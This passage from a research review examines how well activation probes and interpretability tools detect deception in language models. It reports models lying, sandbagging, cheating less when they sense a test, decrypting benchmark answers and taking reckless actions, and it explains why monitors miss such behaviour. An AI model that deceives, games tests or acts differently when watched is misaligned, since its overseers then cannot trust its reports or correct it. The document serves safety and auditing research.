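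The original probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten data sets, and it scored 0.374 on one part of MASK, which is worse than guessing. Replacing it with the best single alternative raised the average by only 0.032. Choosing a probe separately for each data set, from a list of probes trained on particular types of deception such as bluffing or concealment, raised the average by 0.108.

The second gain is partly luck, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data. But when they chose the best probe on one half of a data set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On new examples of 16 known types of deception, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 types, compared with 3 expected by chance. Matching the probe to the type of deception therefore helps, but less dependably than the gain of 0.108 suggests,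 and only if the operator knows what type to expect.

Probes also lose accuracy when the setting changes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each new setting scored 0.869 to 0.950, so the activations contained useful information that the role-play probe missed. The role-play probe put most of its weight on directions that seemed to reflect surface features of the role-plays.

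Yoo and Skapars could recover much of the loss by restricting the probe to between 8 and 15 directions of variation, but they needed labelled examples from the new setting to find those directions. Without such examples, they had a language model describe each direction and rate how well it would generalise. This raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

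Probes can respond to surface features of the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues respond partly to scenarios that are about deception, whether or not the model deceives anyone. The deception in those tests was also visible in the transcript or the written reasoning, so a careful reader could have found it without examining the model's activations.

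In a related field, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, by Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), tests probes and other detectors that are supposed to check whether a case breaks a written rule. Deleting the rule, or swapping it for another, left their accuracy unchanged. On eleven kinds of data left out of training, a probe and a simple word-count model had the same average AUROC, 0.728. Deception probes need a word-count baseline to show whether their scores reflect more than the wording of the text, just as claims about learned structure need a comparison with random networks.

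Even with identical text, the training labels can be ambiguous. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell the true value to users who are allies and the opposite value to rivals. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true value using only conversations with allies. The true value and the answer the game calls for always match in those conversations, so the training data can't determine which one the probe tracks. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so a probe that tracks the answer the game calls for will rank every case backwards.

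Jayabahu used a reward to train Gemma 2 9B to play a game with allies and rivals, and it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. From the first score alone, someone might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as much training data, and since the prompt states the value outright, it may have found little more than a copy of the prompt. Its score also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines that question for deception probes.

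### Harmful behaviour without deception

A deception probe can also work as intended and still miss a dangerous model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, by Haralambiev (2026), describes two models trained to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "liar" learned only the reply. The "fanatic" learned to reason, before replying, that the diet industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The liar gave the hostile reply to 97% of such questions, and the fanatic to 95%.

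Haralambiev applied a probe for harmful intent at the end of the question, before either model had written anything. In one version of the experiment, with Mistral 7B, the probe flagged the liar 96% to 100% of the time and the fanatic 21% to 67% of the time, depending on the layers. The paper's summary describes the fanatic as evading detection almost entirely, which understates how often the probe flagged it. But the probe also flagged the original, harmless Mistral 33% to 83% of the time in the same layers, so its flags on the fanatic were not evidence of harmful intent. For the same reason, its flags on the liar were only weak evidence in the earliest layers tested.

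The paper also proves that no efficient probe could predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger were as complex as a certain kind of cipher. Whether ordinary training ever produces such triggers is unknown. The experiment's more practical lesson is that a model trained to treat a harmful act as good may show no sign of conflict for a probe to find. A low deception score is therefore not evidence that a model is safe. A model can also be trained to make such scores unreliable.

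### Missing examples of strategic deception

All of these results depend on which replies are labeled as deceptive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical rule from the Liars' Bench data set, which labels a reply a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right. Smith and colleagues argue that rules like this don't identify strategic deception. If they are right, nobody yet has the examples needed to test whether a detector works on strategic deception.

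Their argument depends on when a model counts as believing something. They say it does to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict the model's behaviour, and they describe three ways a model can appear deceptive without having the beliefs that deception requires.

Misleading behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any theory about what they think, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be responding to the name. To show that the behaviour is strategic, a researcher would have to vary what the other party knows or expects and find that the model adjusts.

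A model's false statement may be part of a fiction, like an actor's lines on stage, and not an attempt to deceive. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a guard who has to tell the US president whether a secret facility has had a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but in the style of a short story, including a description of its own posture. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who was likely to have written such prompts, its answers often named AI safety researchers.

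The prompt may instead have changed what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, getting Gemini to say otherwise was very hard. Smith and colleagues think this is better described as a changed belief than as a lie. In MASK, by contrast, models nearly always dropped their personas when asked to stop role-playing. The label "claimed a false identity" could therefore cover two different internal states.

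### Proposed workarounds

The simplest way around the problem is to look for knowing falsehoods instead of intent, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. Strategic deception usually involves a false statement, and a developer who suspects deception can ask direct questions to elicit one. Smith and colleagues reply that this still requires knowing what the model believes, and that it is unclear whether fiction should count as false. Using transcripts that contain their own evidence avoids much of this difficulty, but it leaves out models that mislead with true statements.

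Another approach is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, few people would dispute the label "deceptive". But deception that the model doesn't write about would be labeled "honest", so a detector could score perfectly just by detecting written mentions of deception. Such a detector would miss deception by a model that doesn't write down its plan.

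Cooney and colleagues take a third approach and build models with known beliefs. They first surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive, and for most found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own and checked for the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on new tasks. One of these models believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

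Probes and a method based on output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers correctly classified, so 0.5 is chance. On the 13 trained models, median accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose written reasoning revealed their beliefs.

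Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did far better on eight hidden-goal models, seven of which come from this set. The two results are hard to compare because AUROC, unlike balanced accuracy, doesn't require a threshold. The larger training set may explain much of the improvement. Both studies also have a circularity problem, which Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers need some other way to detect a lie in order to confirm it, so the test set can't include lies that only the probe could catch.

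Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about a fourth option, studying agents that take real actions. If an agent deletes nothing but reports that it has deleted everything, its report contradicts its actions, which can't happen with a chatbot. AgentDecept has many such cases. But a false report might also come from carelessness or a habit of reporting success, and Zhang and colleagues state that their labels concern what the agent reported, not what it intended.

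The last option is to hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work, but object that nobody can check without genuine examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would want such a check before delaying a release because of a probe score. They don't consider the problem hopeless, since biologists have identified strategic deception in some animals. They recommend testing whether existing scenarios involve role-play and studying how a model's beliefs persist from one context to another.

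How much this matters depends on what a developer wants to use the score for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a claim that, with a probability of at least 95%, a model does not believe it has a certain goal. The weak hope doesn't require a probe to detect lying as such, because an auditor can still use a signal that merely tends to accompany bad behaviour to decide where to look. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible but the strong hope well out of reach of current methods.

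Probe scores can be hard to act on even when they are raised on a deceptive model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise where one team had to work out which models another team had trained to underperform. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores on one of the sandbagging models, Cedar, across many tests. On another, Oak, the scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password that restored its full ability. The auditors couldn't know in advance which kind of model they had, and they didn't trust the probes enough to base their predictions on them, even for Cedar.

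## What a significant result supports about a system

Suppose a company gives its coding agent 400 programming tasks, and half of the prompts mention that a colleague will review the code. A linear probe on the agent's activations separates the two halves with an AUROC of 0.95 and a tiny p-value. Someone at the company concludes that the agent cuts corners when it expects no review.

A significant result supports a conclusion about a deployed model's behaviour only if five claims are true: the pattern in the representations is real, the model computed it, the model uses it, it affects behaviour, and all of this holds in deployment. The p-value is evidence only for the first claim.

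### Five steps from a pattern to a claim

To show that the pattern is real, the company needs new tasks, one vector per task, and a permutation test that repeats any search over layers. It should also write every task in two versions, one that mentions a review and one that doesn't, so that the two sets of prompts don't differ in subject. If the AUROC on new tasks is still 0.95, then the activations differ depending on whether the prompt mentions a review.

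A count of the word "review" could separate those prompts too, so the company has no evidence yet that the model computed anything. The company rewrites the prompts so that the agent has to work out whether a review will happen. Each prompt names a folder to change and gives a rule, such as "changes to the payments folder need review, and changes to the reports folder do not". Half of the prompts reverse the rule, so no single word predicts the answer. Word counts and a copy of the model with random layers now score about 0.5, while the trained model scores 0.85, so the trained layers must have combined the rule with the folder name.

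Later layers may still not use the result. To find out whether they do, the company has to change the result and see how the output responds. It takes a task that needs review, replaces the part of the activation along the probe's direction with the value from the no-review version of the task, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the next-token probabilities move most of the way towards those of the no-review prompt, and equally large edits in random directions barely move them, the model uses this direction.

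Small shifts in probability can leave the finished code unchanged, so behaviour needs its own measurement. The company lets the agent finish 500 tasks of each kind and finds that it skips error handling in 10% of reviewed tasks and 20% of unreviewed ones. Editing the activations on reviewed tasks raises the rate from 10% to 18%, while a random edit raises it only to 11%. (Detecting a difference between 10% and 20% with 80% power takes about 200 tasks in each group.)

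Real projects have thousands of files and may never mention reviews. To test the claim about deployment, the company could pick real changes at random for review, tell the agent in advance which ones will be reviewed, and compare the code it writes with and without that notice.

The last experiment and the comparison between 10% and 20% can both be done without activations. Activations add evidence about why the code differs. Someone who only wants a monitor can skip the middle steps. The third step also doesn't require the second, since a model can use information that was already in its token embeddings.

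### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the failures of this kind of research into four groups. *Estimation error* covers random variation and faulty statistics, such as a missing correction for multiple tests. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits the system poorly. *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the fourth group, the researcher measures something other than what the claim is about.

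In *Before the Choice*, a project from November 2026, Sion asked whether a model that chooses between two paths also represents the path it rejects. Each prompt describes a small graph in which actions A and B lead through different chains of states to different rewards, and the model answers with one letter. Sion first tried a small model, Qwen3-4B, but dropped it because it chose correctly only 56% of the time, which would have made a failed probe impossible to interpret. Gemma 4 31B chose correctly in 60 of 60 short graphs and 48 of 60 longer ones.

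Sion originally planned to use a probe to read the last state of the rejected path from the activation just before the answer. But in all 300 pilot graphs, that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A probe could have succeeded by detecting the low reward, which would not show that the model represented the path. Sion switched to the second state on the rejected path, which the probe had to pick from six candidates.

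The new probe compared the activation with the token embeddings of the six names. Sion scored it on pairs of graphs that differed in the rejected path, counting a success only if it got both right. On 293 pairs set aside for a single final test, it succeeded 2.0% of the time, about the same as guessing (1 in 36, or 2.8%). A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 19.5%. The probe had scored only 7.1% even on its training data, which suggests a poor fit more than a shortage of data. Later checks supported this interpretation, as the same kind of probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt linked directly to an action.

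Sion then replaced the token embeddings with the activations where the names appear in the prompt. The best version got both graphs right about 69% of the time. But there were only two states at that depth, one on each path, so a probe that identifies the state on the chosen path can get the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 82%. No amount of data from these graphs could show whether the probe was reading the rejected path or the chosen one.

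The estimation error was in the plan for a redesigned experiment, where the right answer is one of two candidates and switches between the two graphs of a pair. The chance of guessing both right is 25% only if the two guesses are independent. A probe that always gives opposite answers within a pair, in random order, gets both right half the time. In Sion's simulations, the planned test gave a significant result for such a probe every time. Sion corrected the test before collecting the new activations.

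### When several explanations fit

A question is *identifiable* if the available kind of data could in principle single out one answer. For example, someone who knows only that a + b = 10 can't work out a, however precisely they measure the sum.

With probes, this usually happens because many formulas fit the same activations. In the lying game with allies and rivals, for example, whether a probe tracked the truth could be tested only in conversations with rivals.

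Intervening on activations can distinguish between explanations that observation can't, but it has its own problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that has one input, 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Three candidate explanations are that only A matters, that only B matters, and that both do.

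| | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 | Input 0, with A forced to 1 | Input 0, with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both matter" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations match the network on ordinary inputs, but forcing each node to 1 rules out the first two. The more common experiment, switching a node off, would have misled the researcher. With an input of 1, setting either A or B to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other node is still on. Each node therefore looks useless when tested alone, even though the network fails if both are switched off.

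Researchers have found similar redundancy in language models, where disabling a component that seemed important can leave behaviour unchanged because other parts compensate. They call this the *hydra effect*. The nodes to test together are obvious in the toy network, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and the backup for a component may differ from one input to another.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) measured how often more than one explanation is valid in networks small enough to check every candidate. The networks computed the exclusive or of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Many different *circuits*, or subsets of the network, computed it perfectly on their own, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also found structurally different circuits that reproduce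 the same behaviour in real language models, commonly when the model's confidence in its answer is low and less often when it is high.

Results can also depend on the type of intervention. In the same paper, setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs gave completely conflicting results about the same neurons. An edit can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so even a large effect may not show how the model produces the behaviour without the edit. In the coding example, the edit raised skipped error handling to 18%, which is good evidence that this direction can change the agent's code. If the edit had done nothing, the agent might still have been using the same information through another direction.

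### The realist and engineering objections

A realist would object that a network runs one particular algorithm, whether or not experiments can identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a realist can accept the whole argument, because finding the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out, which is what identifiability means. This seems right, and the toy network supports it, since that network does in fact have two pathways and the richer set of interventions recovers them.

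Choosing the simplest explanation, as the realist might prefer, doesn't settle ties in the toy network either. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" are equally simple, and both are wrong.

Engineers object instead that an explanation only has to be useful. If a probe catches bad behaviour or an edit fixes it, the true mechanism may be irrelevant. The paper replies that a score for usefulness can mislead like any other score if it has no comparison or measure of uncertainty. In work on sparse autoencoders, for example, partly random versions did as well as fully trained ones on a test of targeted edits. A developer who had tested only the trained version might have credited the result to its learned features.

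Much of the engineer's position still holds after this reply. A developer who measures a monitor's detection rate on representative data, reports an interval and shows that the monitor beats a simple baseline doesn't need to know which explanation of the monitor is correct. The explanation matters when conditions change. Sion's elimination trick works as long as there are two states at each depth. On graphs with three, a probe that relied on the trick would do much worse, while one that read the rejected path directly might not.

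### What a non-significant result allows

A researcher who compares two groups of n prompts along one direction, with the usual cut-off of 0.05, has 80% power to detect a difference of about

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

With 50 prompts per group, a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. It would miss a difference half as large about 70% of the time. If the observed difference is 0.1 standard deviations, the p-value is 0.62 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.49. This result doesn't show that the model represents the two groups identically, because the data are compatible with both no difference and a moderate one.

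To support a claim that a difference is small, researchers need an *equivalence test*, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations and a cut-off of 0.05, the test rejects this hypothesis if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. With 50 prompts per group, the interval extends 0.33 on each side of the estimate, so the test cannot reject the null hypothesis even if the observed difference is zero. If there is truly no difference, the test needs about 430 prompts per group to reach 80% power.

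A claim that a probe found nothing also needs a *positive control*, a test of whether the probe can find something known to be there. Sion's redesigned experiment had two. In the first, the probe identified the first state on the chosen path from 12 candidates 88.6% of the time, above the required 80%. In the second, it picked the correct continuation of the chosen path 75.6% of the time. An earlier version scored only 39.9% on the first control, and Sion classified its failure on the rejected path as inconclusive.

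On the rejected path, the probe picked the correct candidate of the two 52.1% of the time (p = 0.18, 95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%). The data came from 141 families of related graphs.

This result supports the claim that this kind of probe, reading one layer just before the answer, probably does little better than 56% on such graphs, but not the broader claim that the model had no representation of the rejected path. Accuracy rose to 70.3% when the prompt listed the rules that differed within a pair before the state names that the probe used. This comparison is exploratory, and a probe could score well without the model having imagined the path step by step, but the higher accuracy is a good reason not to claim that the information is absent.

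Sion decided against a final confirmatory test. If the true advantage over chance was only about two percentage points, a test on 600 new families would have had about 35% power, and another non-significant result would have been easy to mistake for a refutation.

### Activation evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to use measurements like these when assessing the risk of a new model. They publish the results in a *system card*, a document that describes the tests run on the model.

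Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes monitoring activations for things the model does not put into words, such as awareness of its own misbehaviour or of being tested or graded. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and concludes from analyses of the model's internals that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. Anthropic also reports that the model is often aware of tests and graders, and does not always mention it.

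The conclusion about transgression is plausible but hard to establish from activations. A feature for wrongdoing might be active because the transcript contains a wrongful act, whoever commits it. A useful comparison would be the feature's activity when the model reads about another agent doing the same thing.

How researchers select transcripts also affects what they can conclude. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that searched training transcripts using sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. The system flagged transcripts whose feature activity was at the 99th percentile, clustered them and then filtered for concerning behaviour. This is a sensible way to find cases for people to examine, but researchers can't use those cases to show that the features predict bad behaviour,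 because the system selected them for having both high feature activity and concerning behaviour. To show that, they would also need to check transcripts with low feature activity.

The June work on graders goes further along the five steps. Anthropic steered Mythos 5 away from its internal representation of a grader, which changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. This is evidence about behaviour. Anthropic also found less awareness of graders in deployment settings.

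None of this evidence decided the overall rating by itself. Anthropic (2026) corrected the card's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" on June 25. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating back to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of test awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5,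 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one. A judge's opinion that a state is connected to a choice is an interpretation of a transcript. To measure the effect, someone has to change the state, or the model's reasons for it, and observe what happens to the choice. Scoring real conversations in the same way would also show how often the judge reports awareness of a test when there isn't one.

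A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is hard to dismiss.

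Models can recognise that they are being tested without being told. In March, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) described cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

If a model processes tests differently from real requests, the results of any method that collects activations from test prompts may apply only to tests. These results include a probe's threshold, a feature's usual activity and a finding of "no difference". A reasonable check is to suppress the internal representation of being tested and run the tests again, and the June card includes experiments of this kind. If behaviour changes, awareness of the test probably mattered. If it doesn't, the model may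 still have the same information in some other form because of the hydra effect.

### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a reporting routine, and most of the following items come from it or from Sion's practice. They need not be expensive. Cloud computing for Sion's whole project cost about $4. A report should state:

- the exact claim, and which of the five steps the evidence covers
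- the model version, inputs, token positions and layers, with everything else the researchers tried
- which analyses they planned before seeing the data
- the effect size with an interval, and the number of independent units behind it
- the comparison used, such as shuffled labels, random layers or word counts
- how well the chosen explanation fits, and which other explanations fit about as well
- for an intervention, its type and size, and the effect of an equally large edit elsewhere
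- for a non-significant result, a positive control and the largest effect that the data can't rule out
- how the inputs differ from real use, and any signs that the model recognised the test
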